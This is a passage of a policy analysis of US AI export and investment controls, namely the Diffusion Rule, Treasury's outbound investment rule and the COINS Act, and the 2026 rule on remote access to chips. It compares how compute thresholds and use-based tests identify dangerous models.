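The argument about availability resembles the reasoning behind the floor that Goodman and colleagues calculated for supercomputers in 1995, below which export control was hopeless. But they had also asked engineers how much computing power each military task needed. BIS had no comparable figure for each danger and relied on experts' view of a whole generation of models. According to a summary of the rule on Mondaq, a website for law firms' publications, BIS did not believe any existing model met the criteria. The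 threshold therefore put little burden on developers at first, but nobody could yet check whether it was set at the right level.

The rule also covered weights produced abroad if the developer had used chips made with American technology. A Brazilian company that trained a closed model on Nvidia chips in Brazil would have needed an American license to send the weights to Argentina. However, the rule did not restrict the use of a model over the internet while the weights stayed on the developer's servers. BIS wanted foreign customers to have that access because of the economic benefits.

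### Three tiers of countries

The rule put countries into three groups. The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, faced few restrictions. BIS would normally refuse a license for Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. All other countries, such as India, Switzerland and Poland, were in the middle group.

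Companies based in the top group could receive controlled weights without a license, and could store them in a middle-tier country if the facility met security requirements. BIS would by default refuse licenses for other companies in the middle tier.

Chips were easier to obtain. Middle-tier buyers could import a small number each year without a license. BIS would normally approve larger orders until the country reached its cap, which BIS could double if the government promised to protect the chips. A company that passed a security review could receive far more under a separate allocation. The following table converts these limits, which BIS set in TPP, into H100 chips. The last column shows how long a single cluster of that size would take to reach 10^26 operations at 40 percent of peak speed.

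| Limit for the middle tier | Aggregate TPP | H100 equivalents | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer's small orders in a year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 4.7 years |
| One country's licensed imports, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 59 days |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 73 days |
| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | 9 days |

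A country's licensed chips would probably have been divided among many buyers, but an approved company could have put its whole allocation in one place. By 2027, that company could have had a cluster with about three times the computing power at which Executive Order 14110 had required Americans to report a cluster. BIS set the company allocations to keep these clusters about 12 months, or one generation, behind those needed for the most advanced models, but it did not try to keep the middle tier permanently below 10^26.

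According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the regulations, companies in partner countries that received chips under the main exemption also had to promise not to rent them to outsiders for training controlled models. Regulators warned cloud companies that a customer based outside the partner countries might export such a model after training it, and told them to ask about the customer's plans.

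Large American cloud companies that wanted a single authorization to build data centers around the world had to keep at least half of their controlled computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside the partner group. In BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), Jake Sullivan said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries. He also spoke of a duty to extend America's lead, much as he had in 2022.

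### What the rule exempted

The Diffusion Rule's largest exemption was for published weights, which it did not control regardless of how much computing had gone into them. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a critical essay, explains that export law treats technology as "published" once it is available to the public without limits on passing it on. The essay counts Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen models as published, although Mondaq cautions that whether a model qualifies depends on the terms of its license.

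As a result, oddly, an American developer could have put the weights of a model trained with 10^27 operations on the internet for anyone in Beijing or Tehran to download, but sending the same weights privately to one Indian company would have required a license that BIS expected to refuse.

BIS defended the exemption as suitable for now. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. Open models also let small research groups study safety and let small companies build products such as translation software. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce Department agency, had recommended monitoring open models and keeping the option to restrict future ones if the risks came to outweigh the benefits.

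If the goal is strategic denial, it makes sense not to restrict exports of published weights. The Chinese researchers who built ChatBIT had already downloaded Llama, so requiring a license for further exports would not have kept it from them. A government pursuing denial could still object before a model is published, since publication gives the rival the model for free. After publication, the government can accept the loss and concentrate on protecting the next model.

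A government trying to reduce risk cannot treat the loss in the same way. A license requirement would be equally useless once everyone had a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, but the danger would remain. The government would have to respond in some other way, perhaps by screening DNA orders or by stopping developers from publishing the next such model, neither of which the Diffusion Rule did.

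BIS also exempted closed models that were less capable than the best open one, even if their training had taken more than 10^26 operations. It reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was free. Exporters were to compare models using widely used benchmarks, with guidance from the AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy.

Developers in a rival country could therefore raise the American threshold by publishing a better model. For example, if the rule had been in force in June 2026, Z.ai's release of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 could have allowed American companies to export closed models less capable overall than GLM-5.2. This again fits the goal of denying capabilities to a rival, because the rival already has a better model.

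The exemption is less reassuring for risk reduction because general benchmarks average many abilities. A closed model could be worse than the best open one at writing, translation and school mathematics but much better at designing toxins, and the exemption would still have covered it because its average score was lower.

Developers could also modify an open model and export the result without publishing it, as long as they added only a limited amount of training. BIS's explanation of the rule puts the limit at 2 x 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the original training, whichever is higher. Mondaq's summary gives 10^25 or 10 percent. If the original model took 3 x 10^26 operations, BIS's version would allow another 7.5 x 10^25 and Mondaq's another 3 x 10^25.

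Both limits are far above the compute needed to adapt a model for military use. ChatBIT's fine-tuning took about 4 x 10^18 operations by the estimate given earlier, less than a millionth of either limit. The exemption made it easier to customize open models for businesses, but a count of additional operations could not distinguish a customer-service assistant from an intelligence analyst's tool. BIS would have had to rely on its separate controls on military users.

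As an export control, the rule did not limit what American companies could develop or use at home. A developer in Virginia that lost control of a model above 10^26 would not have violated the provisions on exporting weights. Export law counts showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, but BIS waived the weights license for people employed by companies from the United States or its 18 partners. After Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the federal government no longer required developers to report a domestic 10^26 training run, but the export rule still treated the resulting weights as dangerous.

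### Raising the threshold and lowering it

A rule designed to preserve a lead has to change as the frontier moves. BIS published a schedule in advance that raised an approved company's allocation in one country eightfold between early 2025 and 2027. If frontier clusters grew at the same rate, the company would remain about a year behind, as intended.

A government trying to prevent a particular danger has a different problem, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed to produce it. At the rate of improvement used earlier for hacking ability, 2.5 times a year, the computing needed would fall by a factor of about six in two years. Over the same period, the approved company would have received eight times as many chips. Together, these changes would let it reproduce a given capability

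8 x 2.5^2 = 50 times faster.

A model that would have taken 73 days to train on the company's 2025 allocation would take about a day and a half on its 2027 allocation. The company could still be a full generation behind the American frontier, so denial would have succeeded, but it could much more easily build a model with any danger that had first appeared in 2025.

The threshold for weights also tended to rise, because each improvement in open models would exempt more closed models from control. The rule had no corresponding mechanism to lower the threshold when developers learned to produce the same capability with fewer than 10^26 operations. BIS could have issued a new rule, but it had already argued that controls on models behind the frontier were ineffective because foreign developers could supply similar ones. If that is correct, an American export control cannot contain a dangerous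 capability once smaller models have it, and reducing the risk would require rules that also bind developers in other countries.

Risk reduction could also have justified larger allocations if tests had shown that a generation of models was harmless, but BIS's schedule would have raised the allocations whether or not any tests had been done.

### A first filter or the whole decision

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter, and Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* develops that idea into a procedure for addressing dangers that models do not yet pose but may pose soon. Regulators would set a threshold just above the largest existing models and have developers test every model that exceeded it. If the tests found nothing dangerous, regulators could raise the threshold for the next generation; otherwise, any restrictions would depend on the results.

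Transformer argues mainly that without some threshold, regulators would have to test every new model, which would be a heavy burden for startups and mostly a waste of time. Other possible filters, such as the number of users, are less related to a model's abilities and may be available only after release.

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, argued the opposite in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She called the thresholds in use shortsighted and likely to fail. In her view, the relationship between computing and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and researchers cannot predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Newer small models often outperform older large ones, and developers can improve a model after training, such as by giving it tools or more time to reason. She preferred thresholds that adjust as the field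 changes, combined with other measures of risk.

BIS's own reasoning offers some support for her criticism. The agency explained that closed models outperformed open ones partly because their developers had secret algorithms that achieved more with the same amount of computing. Two models could therefore be trained with the same number of operations but differ in ability, and a government that knew only the number of operations could not tell which was more dangerous.

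Transformer accepts that compute is an imperfect guide. To deal with models that reason for longer, it suggests counting other kinds of computing as well, or adding a clause for models that match the abilities of those above the threshold, which it admits is "a bit of a fudge." Hooker's examples show that a small model can catch up with an older large one, but they don't refute Transformer's argument, which requires only that a new danger will usually appear first in one of the largest models. That is plausible for general-purpose models, but it doesn't help with small biological design tools, and it is little help in dealing with a danger once it has spread.

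Executive Order 14110 used the 10^26 threshold roughly as Transformer recommends. A developer above it had to share information, so a false alarm meant some paperwork. The order was weaker on the next step, because its reporting provisions included no restrictions if the results were alarming.

Under the Diffusion Rule, a developer could lose a sale because its model crossed the same threshold. BIS argued that a presumption of denial would ensure careful scrutiny of every application, but that scrutiny concerned the recipient's security and the risk of a leak. A developer could escape the control only by showing that its model was worse overall than the best open one. Showing that it was bad at biology and hacking was not enough. This is a reasonable way to decide which foreigners should have a powerful model, but it does not assess whether the model is dangerous.

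BIS did expect some safety benefit, because releasing advanced weights and large clusters to the world in stages would give people time to understand the risks of each generation and develop safeguards. That time could have been valuable, but once Trump had revoked Biden's order, the export rule did not require American developers to use it for testing.

### Rescission before enforcement

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule, but shortly before that date BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised a replacement. The Commerce Department objected that the rule would have burdened companies and would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier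 status.

BIS took another 18 months to formally rescind the Diffusion Rule. It did so in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centers abroad. BIS confirmed there that it had never enforced the rule.

There is therefore no record of how the weights control would have worked, how often BIS would have refused a license, or whether companies would have published models to avoid needing one. The objections raised in 2025 would have applied to almost any worldwide licensing system and do not show that 10^26 was too high or too low.

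In 2026, the Trump administration adopted a different way to identify frontier models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Executive Order 14409 calls for classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities to determine whether it is a "covered frontier model." The text in the Federal Register provides for developers to voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

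Direct tests of hacking ability avoid some of Hooker's objections, since they can identify a capable model that took relatively little compute to train. But a developer can decline to take part, and outsiders cannot check a classified benchmark.

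## The US rules on investment in Chinese AI: a test of use beside a scale of compute

BIS used a single compute threshold to decide which model weights needed a license. The Treasury Department's rule on American investment in Chinese AI companies, in force since January 2, 2025, combines several compute thresholds with tests of what a model is for.

The rule carries out an executive order that President Biden signed in August 2023, and its aim is strategic denial. U.S. Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) explains that, along with money, American investors bring management advice, a better reputation, and access to talent, customers and further funding, which could speed up work on military, intelligence, surveillance or hacking technology. Treasury also worried that a government such as China's can force private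 companies to hand technology to its armed forces, which would make a company's commercial products matter even when it has no military customers.

### Bans and notifications

The rule applies to US citizens and permanent residents, American companies, and anyone in the United States. Their duties depend on what kind of AI a company from China, Hong Kong or Macau develops:

| AI that the Chinese company develops | Duty of the American investor |
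|---|---|
| Designed only for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or intended for it | do not invest, however little compute the model took |
| Trained with more than 10^25 operations | do not invest |
| Trained with more than 10^24 operations, mainly on biological sequence data | do not invest |
| Designed partly for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | notify Treasury |
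| Intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing (authorized hacking) or control of robots | notify Treasury |
| Trained with more than 10^23 operations | notify Treasury |
| Anything else | none |

If two rows cover the same deal, the stricter duty applies. An investor who only has to notify can go ahead with the deal and file a form afterwards. Treasury argued that having two levels limits the burden on investors and shows officials how much money is going into what kinds of Chinese technology, which helps them decide on later rules.

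In its 2024 proposal, Treasury asked for comments on alternative compute thresholds. It chose the lowest, 10^23, for notifications, according to National Law Review. JD Supra's *Final Rule Implementing U.S. Outbound Investments Restrictions Goes into Effect* gives Treasury's final thresholds for bans as 10^25 in general and 10^24 for biology, where models need less compute.

The general ban therefore starts at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold BIS used for model weights. A lower threshold makes sense if the aim is to deny a rival advanced AI. BIS wanted to keep the best American models from a rival, so its threshold had to be near the American frontier. An investment rule is about the rival's own models. A threshold of 10^26 would have missed DeepSeek-V3, one of China's best models at the time, by a factor of 30, and even 10^25 misses it by a factor of three.

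Treasury received more than 40 comment letters on its proposal. Some commenters wanted Treasury to drop the notification duty, and one argued that notifications would do nothing about the threat. Another said the whole rule rested on unsupported assumptions about Chinese companies. Others supported the aim but wanted a narrower or clearer rule. Treasury kept both levels and replied that the rule covered only a limited set of investments.

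### Three investments under the rule

Suppose a Chinese startup trains a small model to recognize the radars and missile launchers on warships. The experiment with the Zhousidun images suggests that this could take about 5.5 x 10^16 operations, less than a millionth of the rule's lowest compute threshold. If the startup intends the model for the Chinese navy, an American still cannot invest, because the ban on military AI has no minimum compute.

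Now suppose the startup sells nearly the same model to port authorities for identifying ships. If the startup intends no military use, the American investor has no duty, not even to notify. Adapting the model for the navy later might take only a few hundred new pictures.

A large commercial chatbot raises the opposite problem. A company that trains a model of 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens uses

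C = 6 x (100 x 10^9) x (20 x 10^12) = 1.2 x 10^25 operations.

The rule bans investment in a company developing a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, even if the company only wants to help students with their homework. The threshold therefore covers a model that nobody has yet put to military use but that the army could ask for later. DeepSeek-V3 falls below the threshold, so investment in its developer would require only a notification unless the developer intended the model for one of the banned uses.

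The type of training data can determine whether investing in the developer of a mid-sized model is legal. The protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B took about 6 x 10^23 operations to train, so an investment in its developer would require a notification because of that model. If the developer trained a successor on protein sequences with twice as much compute, the model would cross the biological threshold of 10^24 operations and the investment would become illegal. Investing in the developer of a language model trained with the same amount of compute would still require only a notification.

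The rule does not cover the smallest biological models unless someone intends them for a listed use. A drug-discovery model like the one that generated 40,000 toxic molecules would probably fall below every compute threshold, and its developer would intend it for medicine.

### Proving what a model is for

A test of use can catch a small military model, but someone has to prove the model's purpose. Its design leaves some evidence, such as the labels on training images. Intent is harder to prove because people at the company can avoid writing down their plans. A company can also add a civilian feature so that its product is no longer designed only for military use. The rules would still bar the investment if the company intended military use, but the investor would have less evidence of that intent.

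General-purpose models make the question even harder. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so Norinco's claim to have used DeepSeek's technology in a military vehicle is weak evidence of what DeepSeek intended when it trained them. The rule applies more clearly to a company that adapts a general model for the army, since that company knows its customer. An American could not invest in it under the rule, even if the adaptation took very little compute.

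The rule makes investors responsible for determining whether it covers a deal. They are liable if they knew that it did, were aware of a high probability that it did, or would have found out through a "reasonable and diligent inquiry." Liability depends on their knowledge at the time of the deal, so an investor who makes proper inquiries is not liable if the company takes on a military customer two years later.

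Commenters objected that the company being investigated has most of the relevant information and may regard it as secret, and that companies in China are hard to investigate. Some asked for a safe harbor, which would protect investors from penalties if they took agreed steps, such as getting the company's written assurances. Treasury refused, but added a paragraph promising to consider all the circumstances of a deal. It also suggested that investors ask for written assurances when they cannot find the facts themselves. An assurance helps an investor show good faith, but a company could sign one while hiding its military work.

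The compute thresholds have a similar weakness, since the investor usually has to rely on the developer's figure. But that figure describes training that has already happened, and the investor can check it roughly if the model's parameter and token counts are published, whereas no calculation can check an intended use.

By October 2026, Treasury had received about 100 notifications of investments in chips and AI, according to A&O Shearman's *Treasury Proposes Significant Expansion Of U.S. Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026). Dechert's *The Outbound Investment Net Widens* (2026) reports that Treasury announced its first penalty that month, a $200,000 fine for failing to notify it of an AI investment of roughly $92,000 made through a fund. A fine of more than twice the investment gives others a strong reason to file, but because the case concerned a failure to file, it does not show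 whether Treasury could prove that a company had military plans that it denied.

The rule also deliberately exempts most purchases of publicly traded shares, so Americans can generally buy stock in a Chinese AI company as long as it doesn't come with unusual rights. Treasury considered routine financial activity unlikely to bring the advice and contacts it was worried about. The exception fits that aim, but it means a company can have American shareholders at almost any level of compute.

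### Older export controls based on use

Export officials have dealt with the problem of proving use for much longer. Most export controls list items by technical description. A catch-all control covers unlisted items if the exporter knows they are for a forbidden use. For example, an ordinary laptop can need a license if the exporter knows it is going to a weapons laboratory. The United States introduced such controls in the early 1990s for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and for missiles, and in 2021 BIS added one for military intelligence services in China and several other countries.

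BIS also has a rule on military users in China generally, but it covers only certain items. A catch-all covering every item that any Chinese military unit might use would have affected an enormous amount of ordinary trade.

A catch-all control has no performance threshold for a buyer to stay below, and it doesn't go out of date as computers get faster. But it depends heavily on what the exporter knows. If the exporter has no reason to suspect the buyer, it doesn't need a license, so a buyer with a convincing cover story can get the goods. BIS can partly make up for this by telling a company that it needs a license for a particular customer, which lets officials act on intelligence the company doesn't have.

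In May 2025, when BIS announced that it would drop the Diffusion Rule, it also published guidance on how the catch-all controls apply to training AI models. A company may need a license to send advanced chips to a cloud provider, even in a friendly country, if it knows that the provider will use them to train a model that a customer wants for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This applies to customers headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Americans may also need a license to provide services that support such training. If a provider already has the chips, switching them to this work can also require a license.

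The guidance sets no FLOP threshold for the model, so it applies to a small model for a Chinese military intelligence service as much as to a large one. A cloud provider still faces much the same difficulty as an investor, because it can measure how many chips a customer rents and for how long but cannot tell from that whether the customer is building a translation tool or a system for sorting intercepted messages. The customer can also rent through another company, and a small model may not need rented chips at all.

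Catch-all controls and the Treasury rule can therefore both miss a model that takes little compute and has a plausible civilian purpose. Treasury's compute thresholds add protection only against large models with no declared military purpose.

### The COINS Act and the proposal to drop the thresholds

Congress gave the investment rules their own legal basis on December 18, 2025, by passing the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, as part of the annual defense act. The Act's stated reason for restricting investment, in a passage that Counsel Stack reproduces, is technology that benefits a foreign adversary's military modernization, surveillance and human rights abuses. The Act added Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro to the list of countries, although sanctions already blocked most American investment there. It left the compute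 thresholds to Treasury, and the law firm Latham & Watkins pointed out that Treasury could change or abolish them.

In October 2026, Treasury proposed to abolish the tests of use and compute. The proposal would bar Americans from making a covered investment in a company from a listed country if it developed any AI system, whatever the system's size or purpose. The proposal refers to these as "super intelligence" systems, the term that federal agencies now have to use for AI of any capability.

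Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) quotes Treasury's explanation that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models." One reason, according to National Law Review's *Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Bans Biotech and Chinese AI*, is that developers can improve a model without a larger training run, for example by training on artificial data or refining the model afterwards. Treasury also found that uses had become harder to separate.

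The objection to compute thresholds is sound. At the 2.5-fold yearly gain in efficiency used earlier, a developer could match the 1.2 x 10^25 chatbot a year later with about 4.8 x 10^24 operations, and an investment that Treasury had banned would need only a notification. But the weakness of any single measure doesn't by itself justify a complete ban, because the 2025 rule used more than one. Treasury's point about uses is stronger. If neither compute nor purpose reliably identifies the models that matter, a rule that combines them will still miss some, such as the ship-recognition model.

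A complete ban closes that gap, but it also catches many models that are not militarily useful, because it works like a compute threshold of zero. It would catch all twelve of the invented models in the first section, of which only four, including the drone and radar models, are militarily useful. Holland & Knight expect it to reach most companies in China with an AI-enabled product. The definition includes robots, autonomous vehicles and applications built on somebody else's model. A company that only customizes an off-the-shelf system for its own internal, non-commercial use would escape the ban, but one that sold the result would not.

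Whether the false alarms are acceptable depends on the purpose of the rules. They would cost American investors some profit and deprive Chinese companies of some useful backers. A government seeking the largest possible lead might accept or even welcome those losses, but one concerned only with military uses would have less reason to stop an investment in crop-disease software. Treasury would also lose information, because investors would no longer notify it of the AI deals that are now legal. These notifications are one of its few ways to learn which Chinese developers attract American money.

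The COINS Act did not require this choice. It allows Treasury to set technical parameters for both banned and notifiable AI, as National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026) notes. Treasury asked for comments, including suggested alternatives, by December 7, 2026, and the Act requires final rules by March 13, 2027. The 2025 thresholds and tests of use apply until new rules take effect.

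The same proposal would ban American investment in much of Chinese biotechnology, including vaccines, small-molecule medicines and bioinformatics tools. Treasury has added the sector to a program for denying technology to rivals. The ban would apply whether or not a product could help someone make a weapon, so it would cover a company making an ordinary cancer drug as well as the drug-discovery company that the 2025 rule did not cover.

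### Developers outside the rule

Neither version of the investment rule limits what American developers build. Americans can invest freely in a Texas company that develops the same surveillance system as a company in Shenzhen, or that trains a model with 10^26 operations. They can also invest in a French company doing the same work, unless it has close enough ties to China or another listed country.

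The rule also requires nothing of the Chinese developer. It would block American investment whether or not the company had tested its model carefully and protected it from theft. A developer that found the money elsewhere could train the same model with no additional safeguards.

The difference in treatment between American and Chinese developers is especially clear for biological models. When the investment rule took effect on January 2, 2025, Biden's Executive Order 14110 still required American developers to report large biological models, at a threshold one-tenth of that for the investment ban. President Trump revoked the order 18 days later, while the investment rule stayed in force.

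## The November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips

Chinese companies that could not buy the fastest American AI chips could still rent them. A company in Shenzhen could pay a data center in Malaysia for time on its chips, send data over the internet and download the finished model without a chip entering China. As American controls tightened in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from data centers rented abroad and another 7 percent from smuggled chips.

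The rule that BIS put into force on November 19, 2026, is meant to stop this. It is an interim final rule, so it already applies even though BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027.

### When a data center's suppliers need a license

An exporter needs a license to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data center if it knows that the data center gives or will give certain companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. These are companies based in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, and their subsidiaries anywhere. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 countries in the group, including China, but also Haiti and the Central African Republic, which are not expected to train frontier models.

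The exporter has to find out how the data center screens its customers. If the data center cannot or will not explain, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about a forbidden use. The rule still applies after the sale. A Thai data center that bought chips for Thai customers would need a license before giving a Chinese company access above the limit, even if the chips never moved. The rule also covers a customer from another country that rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company or provides a model to a Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

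Splitting the chips among several buildings does not avoid the limit if the sites are "linked data centers," which share resources and workloads as a single whole, even if the link is only digital. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds it unclear whether a data center must add together the chips rented by separate customers. For example, two unrelated Chinese companies that each rent 500 H100s at one site would exceed the limit only if their chips are counted together.

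BIS reviews applications for remote access case by case, but it presumes it will refuse a Chinese company that wants to buy the newest chips. Renting them therefore now gets a less strict review than buying them. One possible justification is that a data center can cut off a customer more easily than anyone can recover a chip already in China.

In the same document, BIS also reinterpreted a 2023 control as requiring a license whenever companies from these countries use more than half of a data center's computing power, however small the data center. A Chinese company that rents 600 of a site's 1,000 H100s would need a license under this reading, even though it is below 12 million TPP. The older control is stricter for any site with fewer than about 1,500 H100s. BIS maintains that the control always had this meaning and has asked companies that broke it to report themselves.

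### What 12 million TPP can do

BIS did not translate the limit into chips, but National Law Review did. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit is

12,000,000 / 15,832 = about 758 chips.

Dividing by the bit length gives the speed at 16 bits:

12,000,000 / 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 x 10^17, operations per second.

If the chips reach 40 percent of that peak, then in 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds, they perform

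C = 0.4 x (7.5 x 10^17) x (7.78 x 10^6) = about 2.3 x 10^24 FLOP.

That is about a fortieth of 10^26. The table below shows how long a customer at the limit would need to repeat some of the training runs discussed earlier.

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Time at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition (ArcFace) | 7 x 10^18 | 23 seconds |
| The Llama model behind ChatBIT | 7.8 x 10^22 | 3 days |
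| Protein model (xTrimoPGLM-100B) | 6 x 10^23 | 23 days |
| DNA model (Evo 2) | 2.2 x 10^24 | 85 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 x 10^24 | 4 months |
| A model at the EU's threshold | 10^25 | 13 months |
| A model at the 10^26 threshold | 10^26 | 10.6 years |

These times assume that the customer uses every chip for one training run without interruption. At 30 percent of peak speed, the last run would take about 14 years. With 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, it would take 5.3 years. Renting newer chips doesn't change the calculation, because a customer reaches the limit with 334 of Nvidia's faster B200s.

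Using several sites could make a much larger difference. A customer with ten unlinked data centers, each just below the limit, could train ten separate models of 2.3 x 10^24 FLOP each in 90 days. If all ten sites could work on one model, its training would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 13 months. The sites would have to exchange results constantly, which would slow the training and might make them linked data centers under the rule. But the definition seems to concern how the facilities operate together, and a customer could try to coordinate the sites with its own software without the owners knowing about one another.

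Better algorithms also weaken the limit. If training became 2.5 times as efficient each year, the rate used earlier, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 10^24 in five years, and 758 H100s could train it in roughly 40 days.

The limit is strict by earlier American standards. It is less than a hundredth of the cluster size that Biden's safety order required Americans to report. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls it "notably low" because the rescinded AI Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer import more than twice as much without a license.

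### Four dangers and one number

The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the rule by citing what advanced models could do for military and intelligence services. Its examples are more effective weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and cyber-disruption, the theft of algorithms, and "weaponized disinformation." The list combines possible catastrophes with ordinary military advantages, much as the justification for the Diffusion Rule did.

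These dangers require very different amounts of compute. A conventional weapon such as an AI-guided drone can use a model that 758 H100s could train almost instantly. For biological weapons, a developer below the limit could match Evo 2's training compute in under three months. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but this developer would not have to.

Disinformation depends mostly on running a model that already exists. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 7.4 x 10^10 operations to produce a token. Even at 4 percent of their peak speed, 758 H100s running it could generate about 400,000 tokens a second, enough for 350 million short posts a day. Running an existing model is also enough for many cyberattacks. At 40 percent of peak speed, the same chips could run more than 1,700 attempts a day like those GPT-6.2 Astra made on AISI's simulated network, assuming a model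 that uses 100 billion parameters per token.

The limit is a more serious obstacle to training a new frontier model, including one with strong hacking skills. But if preventing such training were the only aim, BIS could have set the limit much higher. A limit of about 127 million TPP, or 8,000 H100s, would be enough to keep a customer from reaching 10^26 FLOP in less than a year. The lower limit makes more sense if BIS expects customers to combine several sites, or expects algorithms to keep improving.

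The rule's summary refers only to "significant volumes of compute," without giving the threshold or a reason for it. The summary gives no sign that BIS worked out how much computing each danger requires, as Goodman and colleagues tried to do for supercomputers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that companies use the comment period to comment on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites.

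In its announcement, BIS gives a simpler purpose, which is to keep companies from getting around the existing chip restrictions. That purpose does not depend on any estimate of danger. A Chinese company needs a license to buy even one controlled chip, so a remote-access limit consistent with the sales controls would be zero. The 12 million TPP limit therefore looks like an allowance for customers too small to justify the paperwork.

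Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) commented in 2023, when officials were first considering controls on rented compute, that each aim of the controls needs its own response. The new rule illustrates why, since each aim requires different information. To stop Chinese companies from avoiding the chip controls, BIS has to know where a customer's parent company is based and how much computing the customer rents. To keep computing from a military, it has to know what the customer is doing, even if the customer uses only a few chips. To find dangerous models before they cause a catastrophe, a government would need reports on large training runs by any customer, including American ones. BIS's rule responds to the first aim and cites the dangers behind the other two.

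### Recommendation systems and American data centers

The license requirement does not apply to computing that a data center provides only for "commercial recommender systems," such as software that chooses which products an online shop displays or which videos a social media app plays next. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest things to users. Software that generates text, images or other new content does not qualify. The supplier must report the customer, the amount of computing and the checks it has made.

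BIS justifies the exemption by saying that these systems "do not pose the same national security threat." That is persuasive for weapons, since a system that ranks products cannot design a pathogen. The exemption spares large retailers and social media companies an unnecessary license, which a limit on TPP alone could not do. BIS's reasoning is less persuasive for disinformation, because a social media company's recommendation system determines which posts millions of people see. A government trying to spread a false story might find such a system more useful than another chatbot.

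One weakness of the exemption is that it depends on how the chips are used. The same chips could rank videos during the day and train a language model at night, and the supplier would have to detect the change. The rule is also unclear about how long the exemption lasts. Katten points out that BIS's explanation gives data centers serving recommender systems 90 days before they need a license, although the regulation itself exempts them.

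The rule covers only exports and transfers abroad, so it does not apply to data centers inside the United States. A Chinese company could rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia without a license under this rule, but an exporter would need a license to supply a Malaysian data center that rented 800 H100s to the same company. The separate controls on weapons and military intelligence could still apply to the Virginia rental.

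The distinction makes some sense for reducing risk, because American officials can investigate a data center in Virginia and order it to stop. But the rule does not require officials to investigate, or the operator to report what its customers train. The distinction is harder to defend as a means of denial, because the Chinese company gets the same model either way.

American cloud companies are not exempt from the 12 million TPP limit when they operate abroad. Another part of the rule requires a license to ship advanced chips, for any purpose, to five countries where BIS considers the risk of smuggling higher than normal: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients based in the United States, including cloud companies, can still receive chips in these countries without a license if their suppliers file monthly reports.

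Like the Diffusion Rule and the investment rule, this rule does not limit American developers or the American military. BIS could ask about a Chinese developer's safety testing when it reviews a license application, but the rule does not make approval depend on the answer.

### The January 2026 rule on sales to China

The January BIS rule that eased the review of H200 sales to China also covers less advanced chips. Its conditions, published in the Federal Register, bar military uses and require the buyer to screen for unauthorized remote users. They also limit a seller's total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what it ships to US customers.

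An H200 has the same TPP as an H100. If Nvidia shipped 100,000 H200s to American customers, it could seek licenses to export up to 50,000 to China, or about 66 times the limit for renting. Those 50,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months if they were in a single cluster.

The two rules are hard to reconcile if the danger is the amount of computing that Chinese companies control. Chips in China are less exposed to American pressure than chips in Malaysia, and a Chinese ministry can take them over. The 50 percent condition doesn't measure danger either, because China's allowance doubles whenever American purchases double.

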